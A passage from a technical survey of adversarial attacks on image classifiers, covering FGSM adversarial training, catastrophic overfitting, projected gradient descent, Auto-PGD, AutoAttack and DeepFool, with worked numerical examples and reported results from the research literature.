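Tanay and Griffin object to the third step. The score is also a sum over n features, so if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the score grows with n too, and the attack's effect stays the same size relative to it. They trained one linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and another at 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an l_2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both changes are 0.16 when divided by the image width, so the change was about as visible in the small images as in the large ones.

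The objection is convincing for enlarged images, where the new pixels mostly repeat the old ones. It is weaker if the terms in the score largely cancel, because the score then grows more slowly than n while the effect of the attack still grows in proportion to n.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so an attacker could reach the decision boundary only by turning the right half grey, which people would also see as halfway between the classes. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin argue that they arise when the decision boundary lies close to the data, which can happen if the boundary tilts in a direction in which the data hardly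 vary.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the fourth step directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their input space divides into regions where the network is exactly affine. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every region on the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many regions, usually more than a line in a random direction. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't require the line to stay in one region, only that the gradient stay roughly constant. But the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

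The attack had still changed the labels of these images. FGSM can therefore succeed even when the linearisation is poor, because the loss only has to rise enough over the whole step. This weakens one of the arguments made by Goodfellow and colleagues, who took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence that networks are close to linear.

Other findings support a weaker version of the argument. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that removing the nonlinear units from a network's later layers produced adversarial examples that fooled other networks more often. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) points to plots in which the decision boundaries near random CIFAR-10 images look roughly straight. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*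 (2021) lists evidence on both sides. Near-linear behaviour probably helps explain why one step often works, but it doesn't predict which models are vulnerable or how large a change they can withstand.

### Training on single-step examples

Because FGSM needs only one extra gradient, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples throughout training. They minimised the average of the losses on the original input and its FGSM version. For a maxout network on MNIST, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size had little effect, giving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits.

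For logistic regression, training on FGSM examples is the same as subtracting epsilon·||w||_1 from every margin before computing the loss. This penalises large weights, but the penalty fades once the model's predictions are confident enough that the loss is almost flat.

The 17.9% figure measures resistance to the single-step attack used in training, so it doesn't show that the network would resist a stronger attack with the same budget.

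### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a failure in which a network still resists the single-step attack but loses almost all its resistance to iterated attacks. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) and attacked them with 50-step PGD.

| Starting point of the training attack | Step size | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy under PGD |
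|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point in the ball | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point in the ball | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point in the ball | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Training with seven-step PGD gave 50.69%, but took 69 minutes instead of about 12.

The collapse is sudden. In one run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so a developer who tested only with FGSM would have seen a large improvement.

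Wong and colleagues thought a random start helped FGSM training by making the examples more varied. FGSM alone produces only corners of the l_inf ball, except where values are clipped or gradients are zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with PGD but moving each final perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so lack of variety was not the problem with FGSM training.

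They argue instead that a random start mainly shortens the change, which makes the linearisation more accurate. A random start followed by a step of 10/255 produces a change with about the same average l_2 length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. When they stopped training before the collapse, robust accuracy was 45.35% with the plain 7/255 step, 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full 8/255 step. Training collapsed at a budget of 10/255 even with a random start. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that a random start delays the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70, but doesn't prevent it.

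As in the curved example, a network can resist the full step and still be vulnerable to shorter ones. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a collapsed network trained with steps of 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they moved images 2/255 in the FGSM direction but stayed high at 6/255.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few training examples already have a lower loss after the attack step than before it. The curved example behaves this way with a budget of 0.31, where the margin rises from 0.010 to 0.013. Teymourian and colleagues compare the input gradients before and after the step and find that their directions start to diverge about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separate.

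Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights at short intervals and found that most of the collapse took about 75 batches. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69 to 77% of the robust accuracy. Pan concludes that training can't correct the drift because the loss barely changes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to output a particular label whenever the input contains a planted pattern. The two accounts may be compatible, since Pan describes how the weights move and the backdoor account describes what the network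 learns.

### Single-step training in 2025 and 2026

Single-step training can now come close to PGD training if it includes extra measures against the collapse. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than 20 methods with the same networks, data and schedule, and tested them with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods reached a robust accuracy of about 50%, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights, and took between a third and a half of the time. One of them, LIET, scored 19.88% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, slightly above the 19.77% for PGD training.

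Some methods remain unreliable. NuAT had the best single-step result on CIFAR-10, at 50.10%, but reached only 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet. ELLE averaged 32.46% over three CIFAR-10 runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Plain FGSM training reached 37.28%, but Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, so a later collapse would not have affected this figure.

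Changing the shape of the step also helps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step with an l_p step, and adds a random start and a penalty on differences between the network's outputs before and after the attack. This method reached 49.62% on CIFAR-10. The same method with the sign step collapsed in one of three runs.

Pan's own method resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. It reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with no lasting collapse in four runs, while half the runs without resets collapsed. Four runs are too few to show that the method is reliable, and Pan calculates that the true rate of collapse could be as high as 53%. The resets also don't work for plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights.

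## Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a fixed-budget attack that takes many small steps instead of one large one. The attacker recomputes the input gradient after every step, which can correct the direction of the attack when the model is nonlinear. If a step leaves the allowed region, the attacker moves the input back to the nearest allowed point.

### The algorithm

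The attacker chooses a budget epsilon, a step size alpha and a number of steps N. The allowed set S contains every input that is within epsilon of the original and satisfies the box constraint.

1. Start at a random point of S and store it as the best so far.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of size alpha in the direction that raises the linearised loss most. Under l_inf, this means adding alpha · sign(g).
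4. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest point of S.
5. If the loss there is higher than the stored one, store the new point instead.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until N steps are complete, then return the stored point.

The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.

In the two-feature example, with an l_inf budget of 0.2, a step size of 0.05 and no random start, PGD moves from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.3) in four steps. A fifth step reaches (0.35, 0.25), and the projection moves the point back to (0.4, 0.3). FGSM reaches the same point in one step because the gradient of an affine margin has the same direction everywhere.

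The standard PGD code in three popular libraries leaves out step 5. It doesn't check whether an earlier iteration has already changed the label, as Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*.

### From the basic iterative method to PGD

The malware attack that Biggio and colleagues published in 2013 already took gradient steps and moved the result back into the allowed region. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the basic iterative method for images in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). It starts at the original image, repeats the FGSM step with a small alpha, and clips each pixel after every step so that it stays within epsilon of its original value and between 0 and 255. They changed each pixel by 1 per step and used the smaller of epsilon + 4 and 1.25 · epsilon as the number of steps. For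 a budget of 8, that gives 10 steps, which is enough to reach the edge of the ball.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with the Inception v3 network. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets lowered it little further until epsilon passed 32. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM did at budgets below 48. They explain that FGSM adds noise of size epsilon to every pixel, which at large budgets makes the picture unrecognizable to people too, while repeated small steps find finer changes.

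They also proposed a targeted version, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. The targeted version aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and it made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) kept the same update but started it from a random point in the ball. They named the attack projected gradient descent, after the general optimisation method, and built a training method around it. An attacker can run it several times from different starting points and keep the best result.

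### Steps and projections under each norm

The dual-norm argument used for FGSM also gives the best step for the linearised loss. The projection depends on the shape of the ball. In the table, r is the total change from the original input.

| Norm | Step of size alpha | Projection of r onto the ball |
|---|---|---|
| l_inf | alpha · sign(g) | Limit each ri to between −epsilon and epsilon |
| l_2 | alpha · g/‖g‖_2 | If r is longer than epsilon, shorten it to epsilon |
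| l_1 | alpha on the feature with the largest gradient, in the direction of its sign | If the total exceeds epsilon, reduce every absolute change by the same amount, stopping at 0, until the total is epsilon |

For example, the change (0.5, 0.4) has an l_1 size of 0.9. With a budget of 0.4, the projection reduces both entries by 0.25, which gives (0.25, 0.15).

The perturbed input must also stay inside the box. Under l_inf, projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the box gives the nearest point that satisfies both limits, because both apply to each feature separately. Under l_1 and l_2, the features share one budget, so clipping can leave part of it unused. Suppose the original input is (0.9, 0.5) and the proposed change is again (0.5, 0.4). The l_1 projection reduces the change to (0.25, 0.15), but the first feature can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1. Clipping reduces the change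 to (0.1, 0.15), which uses 0.25 of the budget of 0.4.

The nearest allowed change is (0.1, 0.3), which uses the whole budget. To find it, the attacker reduces each entry by only 0.1, then caps it at the room left for that feature. Clipping before projecting also misses this point, giving (0.05, 0.35). The straight-line distance from the proposed change is 0.45 for that result and 0.41 for the exact answer.

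*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that projecting exactly onto the intersection of the l_1 ball and the valid pixel range takes about as much computation as projecting onto the l_1 ball alone. It also proves that projecting onto the ball and then clipping never leaves the input farther from the original in l_1 distance than the exact projection does, and often leaves it closer, so the attack cannot reach part of the allowed set. The problem is largest under l_1 because the usual budget of 12 is much larger than the 0.5 used for l_2 or the 8/255 used for l_inf.

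The box also changes the best l_1 step. In the two-feature example, an attacker with an l_1 budget of 0.7 would, without the box, lower the second feature by 0.7, because it has the larger gradient. With the box, that feature starts at 0.5 and can't go below 0, so the attacker lowers it by 0.5 and uses the remaining 0.2 on the first feature. With more features, the attacker changes them in order of gradient size, largest first, until the budget runs out. Croce and Hein calculate that, for a random image and a reasonable range of budgets epsilon, such a step changes more than 2 · epsilon features on average. With a budget of 12, that is more than 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

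### Step size, cycles and the best iterate

In the curved example, where the margin is m(t) = 0.01 − 0.3t + t², FGSM with a budget of 0.3 stepped past the range where the label is wrong, which runs from t = 0.038 to t = 0.262. The margin is lowest at t = 0.15, where it is −0.0125.

Now suppose the attacker runs PGD from t = 0 with the same budget and alpha = 0.1. The slope at 0 is −0.3, so the attacker increases t to 0.1. The margin there is −0.01 and the label is wrong, so the attack has succeeded. The slope is still negative, at −0.1, so the attacker steps to t = 0.2, where the margin is again −0.01. The slope there is +0.1, so the attacker steps back to 0.1. The attack then alternates between 0.1 and 0.2 and never reaches 0.15.

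The cycle occurs because every sign step has the same length, however small the gradient becomes near the minimum. The table shows the first four steps for other step sizes.

| Alpha | Values of t | Lowest margin reached | Label at the fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0.3, 0 | 0.01 | Correct |
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 | −0.01 | Correct |
| 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | −0.01 | Wrong |
| 0.05 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 | −0.0125 | Wrong |
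| 0.005 | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 | 0.0044 | Correct |

The attack steps over every adversarial example if alpha is too large, and runs out of steps before it reaches one if alpha is too small. The run with alpha = 0.2 changes the label on its first and third steps, but after four steps it is back at the original input. Software that returns only the last point would report that this attack had failed, so the attacker should store the best point.

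The run with alpha = 0.05 finds the exact minimum only because 0.15 is a multiple of 0.05. With alpha = 0.04, the attack eventually alternates between 0.12 and 0.16. A random start shifts the sequence, which can help. Starting from t = 0.03 with alpha = 0.1, the attack alternates between 0.13 and 0.23. The margin at 0.13 is −0.0121, lower than the −0.01 the attack reached from t = 0.

### Min-max training

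Mądry and colleagues combine attack and defence in one problem:

minimise, over the weights, the average over the data of the highest L(x + r, y) that any allowed change r can produce.

The inner problem is the fixed-budget attack, which looks for the highest loss on one input, and the outer problem is training. If the inner maximum is low enough, no allowed change to that input can fool the network. This guarantee requires finding the true maximum, because a weak attack can return a low loss even when an allowed change would produce a much higher one.

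To train a network this way, they run PGD on each batch of training data from new random starting points, then update the weights with the gradient of the loss at the altered inputs. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, supports using this gradient. If the loss is smooth and has a single worst-case input, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that input. They can therefore treat the altered input as fixed instead of working out how it would change with the weights. Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly, since many of their units aren't smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In the experiments, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

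On MNIST, adversarial training used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. The trained network classified 93.2% of the digits correctly under the same attack, while an ordinary network classified 6.4% correctly under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, training used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. The trained network had an accuracy of 45.8% under 20-step PGD, compared with 3.5% for the ordinary one. Without an attack, its accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary network.

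Small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every input, although ordinary training gave them good accuracy. Mądry and colleagues conclude that robust classification needs larger networks, because the decision boundary has to stay outside a whole ball around each input.

### Is PGD enough to test against?

A first-order attack uses gradients but no information about curvature. Mądry and colleagues argue that a network that resists PGD will resist every first-order attack. Their main evidence comes from running PGD from 100,000 random points in the l_inf ball around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, but the runs ended at different points. The distances between these end points were close to those between random points in the ball, and the loss dipped along the straight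 line from one to another.

They infer that the loss has many separate peaks of similar height within the ball, and conjecture that no attack based on the loss gradient will find a much higher one. They acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist.

If none of 100,000 random restarts reaches a higher peak in the loss, then probably fewer than about 3 in 100,000 random starts lead to one. But in a space with so many dimensions, a region can be wide and still contain very few of the possible starting points. Suppose every start in a region half as wide as the ball in each of MNIST's 784 dimensions leads to a higher peak. That region takes up about one part in 10^236 of the ball, so random starts would never hit it, but an attack that chose its starting point differently might.

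Attacks that reach similar losses can still produce different labels, because a small difference in loss can change the label near the decision boundary. In the paper's MNIST results, the trained network's robust accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps from one start, 90.4% under 40 steps from 20 starts, and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starts.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested the conjecture more widely. Their combined attack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%, so the conjecture was nearly right for this network, which was trained with PGD. It was badly wrong for some others. One network trained with a different form of adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 64.42% under an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss,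 but only 37.29% under the same attack on another loss, even though both attacks use only gradients. Resistance to PGD is therefore good evidence of robustness for some networks and almost worthless for others, and an evaluator can't determine which case applies from the PGD result alone.

### How PGD fails

PGD's most serious failures come from gradient masking, where a network has adversarial examples within the budget but its gradients don't lead to them. Masking can be deliberate or accidental, and it makes a defence look stronger than it is.

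One cause is the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. Each logit's weight is the probability of its class, minus 1 for the correct class. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, all these weights are close to zero. Under l_inf, the sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so small weights are a problem only when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The sign is then also zero, and the attack doesn't move.

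A network can become this confident without any change in its predicted labels or decision boundaries. For example, multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by 200 reduces the probability of the second class to e^(−200), or about 10^(−87). Single-precision arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, can't represent a number that small.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence with an accuracy of 81.30%. Almost every entry of its input gradient was exactly zero, so PGD had hardly any effect. They then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, and PGD became much more effective. With other attacks, they reduced the network's robust accuracy to 40.22%.

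Gradients can also be zero because of the network's structure. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had learned first-layer filters that output zero for any pixel below a threshold brightness. If the threshold is 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 could raise a pixel from 0.3 to 0.6, but the gradient at 0.3 is zero and so doesn't show that this change would have an effect. This may be why Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes, reduced the network's robust accuracy to 88.56%, while the best of the three gradient attacks that Croce and Hein combined with it reduced it only to 90.57%.

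Randomised defences change the gradient each time the network runs, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each point before taking a step. Their attacks reduced one such defence's robust accuracy from the reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

A poor step size can make PGD fail even when the gradients are informative. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on networks trained against adversarial examples. With every fixed step size they tried, the loss soon levelled off below the highest value they reached by other means. Extra steps therefore don't make up for a bad step size. The best step size also varied between networks, so an evaluator who reuses the setting from an earlier test may overestimate robust accuracy.

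### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to choose its own step size. It starts with a step of 2 · epsilon, enough to cross the whole ball, and checks its progress at fixed points of the run. In a run of 100 steps, it checks after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved then. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far. It also uses momentum, keeping a quarter of the previous movement in each update.

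In the curved example without momentum, the step size alpha starts at 0.6, and the attack alternates between the two ends of the allowed range. After alpha is halved to 0.3, the attack alternates between 0 and 0.3, as in the table. After alpha is halved again to 0.15, the next step from t = 0 lands exactly on the minimum.

Auto-PGD can also use a different loss. The margin loss, which is the margin with its sign reversed, doesn't fade as the network becomes confident, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. They call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

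DLR = −(correct logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the logits 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 200, or adding a constant to them, does not change it. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the predicted label is correct and is positive when it is wrong. The formula needs at least three classes.

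Across 43 networks with l_inf budgets, changing the loss strengthened the attack more than changing the step size. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Auto-PGD left 48.53% with the DLR loss and 49.46% with the ordinary margin loss, but on one network the margin loss left 21 percentage points more accuracy than the DLR loss. For networks trained under l_2, the choice of loss made little difference.

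### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an input as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, run for 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- A targeted version of FAB, a minimum-norm attack by Croce and Hein, with the same numbers of steps and target classes.
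- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients.

All settings are fixed, so the evaluator tunes nothing. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for PGD training and three other defences, at budgets of about 0.031. The other defences are a network trained with a loss that replaces cross-entropy, one with a penalty on its input gradients, and one whose layers pass on only their largest activations.

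| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Replacement for cross-entropy | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Penalty on gradients | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Largest activations only | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

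On the network trained by PGD, the three gradient attacks give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. On each of the other networks, at least one attack fails badly, and which one fails varies. Cross-entropy PGD alone would have put the second network's robust accuracy near 90%, when it is actually zero.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. For example, the network that keeps only its largest activations is a discontinuous function of its input, so its gradients are unreliable for guiding an attack. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack on it with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, its robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, less than half the combined figure in the table. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

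### Detecting cycles and stopping early

The cycles in the curved example also occur in real networks, and an evaluator can save computation by detecting them. With a fixed step size, no momentum and no randomness, PGD's next point depends only on its current one, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same sequence forever. If none of the points in the cycle changes the label, further steps can't succeed.

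Doldo and colleagues store a hash, a short numerical fingerprint, of each change and stop the attack as soon as a hash repeats or the label changes. They tested 12 networks trained to resist attacks, with a step size of epsilon/4 and up to 1,000 steps per image.

| Data | Networks | Reduction in PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% to 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46% to 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | under 2% for two, about 96% for the other two |

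The baseline was PGD that stops when it succeeds but otherwise runs all 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy was identical in every case, as expected from the argument. For one ImageNet network, the number of steps fell from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. On the two CIFAR-100 networks where the number of steps barely fell, most of the images that resisted the attack hadn't produced a cycle after 1,000 steps, and checking for cycles made the runs up to 2% slower. On all 12 networks, successful attacks took a median of two or three steps.

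Doldo and colleagues observed cycles only on the boundary of the ball, while the curved example cycles in the interior. These results are consistent because a point is on the boundary of an l_inf ball when even one feature is at its limit, and the other features can still oscillate, as t does in the example. Most of the cycles they observed had length two, but longer ones also occurred, more often on the small CIFAR images than on ImageNet.

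The 2025 paper also claims that PGD with a fixed step size is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but this needs checking. For one widely used CIFAR-10 network, it reports a robust accuracy of 69.35% under Auto-PGD with five restarts and 62.02% under PGD. Croce and Hein had reported 61.74% for the same network and budget after a single Auto-PGD run of 100 steps. A longer attack shouldn't do so much worse, so the 2025 result may reflect a difference in software or settings. The savings from cycle detection don't depend on this comparison.

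### Do l_1 attacks need concentrated changes?

PGD needs more adaptation under l_1 than under the other norms, because the attacker also has to decide how many features to change in each step. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein extend Auto-PGD to make this choice. Their attack changes a fifth of the features in each step at first, then fewer as the run goes on. It spends the first 60% of its steps in larger balls, with radii of three and then two times epsilon, to find a good starting point for the search in the epsilon-ball. With a budget of 12 and 100 steps, it left a lower robust accuracy than SLIDE, an earlier l_1 version of PGD, on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 networks. The largest gap was on a network where it left 37.1% and SLIDE left 48.8%.

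Training with the same attack produced a network with 60.3% robust accuracy, compared with 51.9% for the next best. Earlier attempts to train with l_1 PGD had mostly failed because of catastrophic overfitting. Croce and Hein suspect that plain l_1 PGD always changes about the same number of features, so the network learns to resist only changes of that kind, but they have no firm explanation.

An l_1 budget limits the total change but lets the attacker put all of it on a few pixels. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether attacks depend on concentrating the change this way. They kept the l_1 budget, capped the change to any single feature, and enforced both limits and the box together with an exact projection during the search. They ran the l_1 version of Auto-PGD, SLIDE and the minimum-norm attack FMN on six pairings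 of a dataset with an ordinarily trained network, for 18 settings in total.

In every setting, a cap of 32/255 or lower on the change to each feature kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The tightest cap that met this standard kept a median of 97% of the original success rate and reduced the largest change to any feature by a median of 80%. The effective number of changed features, defined as the squared l_1 size of the change divided by its squared l_2 size, nearly tripled. This measure equals 1 when only one feature changes and 4 when four change equally. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Auto-PGD succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255.

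The cap has to apply during the search. When Shirian and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10 without a cap and clipped the changes to 16/255 afterward, the attack succeeded 46.7% of the time. When they applied the cap throughout the search, it succeeded 92.2% of the time, because it could make up for the limit on some features by changing others. For FMN, the success rate was 3.8% with clipping afterward and 91.9% with the cap throughout.

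Some of the retained success reflects weakness in the uncapped attacks. On a vision transformer, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped change is also allowed without the cap, so an exact attack would succeed at least as often uncapped, which means the uncapped search missed adversarial examples. In a similar case on ResNet-50, running the attack five times instead of once narrowed the gap from 4.0 to 2.0 percentage points.

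Networks trained to resist attacks gave mixed results. Auto-PGD kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255 against a network trained under l_1, but it kept less than 95% against two networks trained under l_inf at every cap tested, including 64/255. The l_inf networks had learned to resist small changes spread over the whole image, so an attacker probably does need to concentrate the budget on fewer pixels to fool them.

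## DeepFool and later minimum-norm attacks

DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2015. It treats the classifier as affine near the current input, moves to the boundary this approximation predicts, and repeats from there until the label changes. The attacker does not choose a budget or step size, because the margin and its gradient determine the length of each step.

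### The algorithm for two classes

Let f be the margin and ∇f its gradient with respect to the input. The attacker linearises the margin at the current point x and takes the shortest step to the boundary of that approximation. The step is the l_2 solution for an affine classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights:

r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖_2²

The attacker adds r to the current point, recomputes the margin and gradient there, and repeats until the label changes. The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps, multiplied by 1.02.

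In the two-feature example, a single step of (−0.096, −0.128) reaches the boundary, because the margin is affine, so the estimated boundary is the true one. In the curved example, where the margin is m(t) = 0.01 − 0.3t + t², the attack needs more steps.

| Step | t | Margin | Distance left to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0382 |
| 1 | 0.0333 | 0.0011 | 0.0049 |
| 2 | 0.0381 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

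With one feature, this is Newton's method, the standard way to find where a function equals zero. With more features, a single equation has infinitely many solutions, and the attack takes the one nearest to the current point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify this as the normal flow method, an extension of Newton's method. Once the point is close to the boundary, each step roughly squares the remaining error, which is why the values in the last column shrink so fast. In their experiments, DeepFool usually changed the label in fewer than three steps.

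The curved example also shows why DeepFool needs the factor of 1.02. The margin curves upwards, so its tangent reaches zero too early and every step stops just short of the boundary at t = 0.0382. Without the factor, the attack would approach the boundary but never cross it. Multiplying the second value by 1.02 gives 0.0389, where the margin is −0.00015 and the label is wrong. An affine margin needs the factor too, because the step ends exactly on the boundary, where the two classes tie.

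Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) prove in *SuperDeepFool* that DeepFool's steps converge to a boundary point if the gradient changes slowly enough and never gets too small, and the boundary is close enough to the original input. Outside these conditions, the attack can fail. For example, a margin of 0.03 − 0.3t + t² never reaches zero, and DeepFool, starting at t = 0, steps to 0.1 and then alternates between 0.2 and 0.1 without end. Software therefore sets a maximum number of steps.

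### Many classes and other norms

With more than two classes, the attacker linearises the boundary between the predicted class and each other class, uses the affine distance formula to find the nearest boundary, and steps to it. The attacker then recalculates them all, since a different class may be nearest from the new point. Each step needs a gradient for every class considered, so on a ten-class network a step takes several times as much computation as a PGD step.

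In the linear example from Robey and colleagues, the logits are −x2, −x1 and x1, and the input is (0, −1). The boundary with each wrong class is 0.71 away. If DeepFool picks the third class, its step is (0.5, 0.5), which makes the first and third logits equal. Multiplying the step by 1.02 then makes the third logit the largest, and the final change has length 0.72.

For another l_p norm, the attacker measures distances with the dual norm and changes the shape of the step. Each feature moves by

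|f| · |wi|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^q

in the direction that reduces f, where f is the gap in logits, w is its gradient and 1/p + 1/q = 1. With p = 2 this is the step above. With p = 3, q is 1.5, and the change in the two-feature example is (−0.105, −0.121), more even than the l_2 change. Under l_inf, every feature moves by |f|/‖w‖_1, here 0.114. DeepFool then takes the same kind of step as the fast gradient sign method, but calculates the length instead of using a preset budget. The formula breaks down for l_1, where q is infinite and the shortest step moves only the feature with the largest gradient.

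### The experiments of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and with the L-BFGS search of Szegedy's group. The table gives the average l_2 length of the change, divided by the l_2 length of the image.

| Network | Data | DeepFool | Gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
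| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

DeepFool's clearest advance in 2015 was finding perturbations as small as or smaller than those from L-BFGS in much less time. On Network in Network, it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 seconds for L-BFGS and 0.18 seconds for the gradient sign method.

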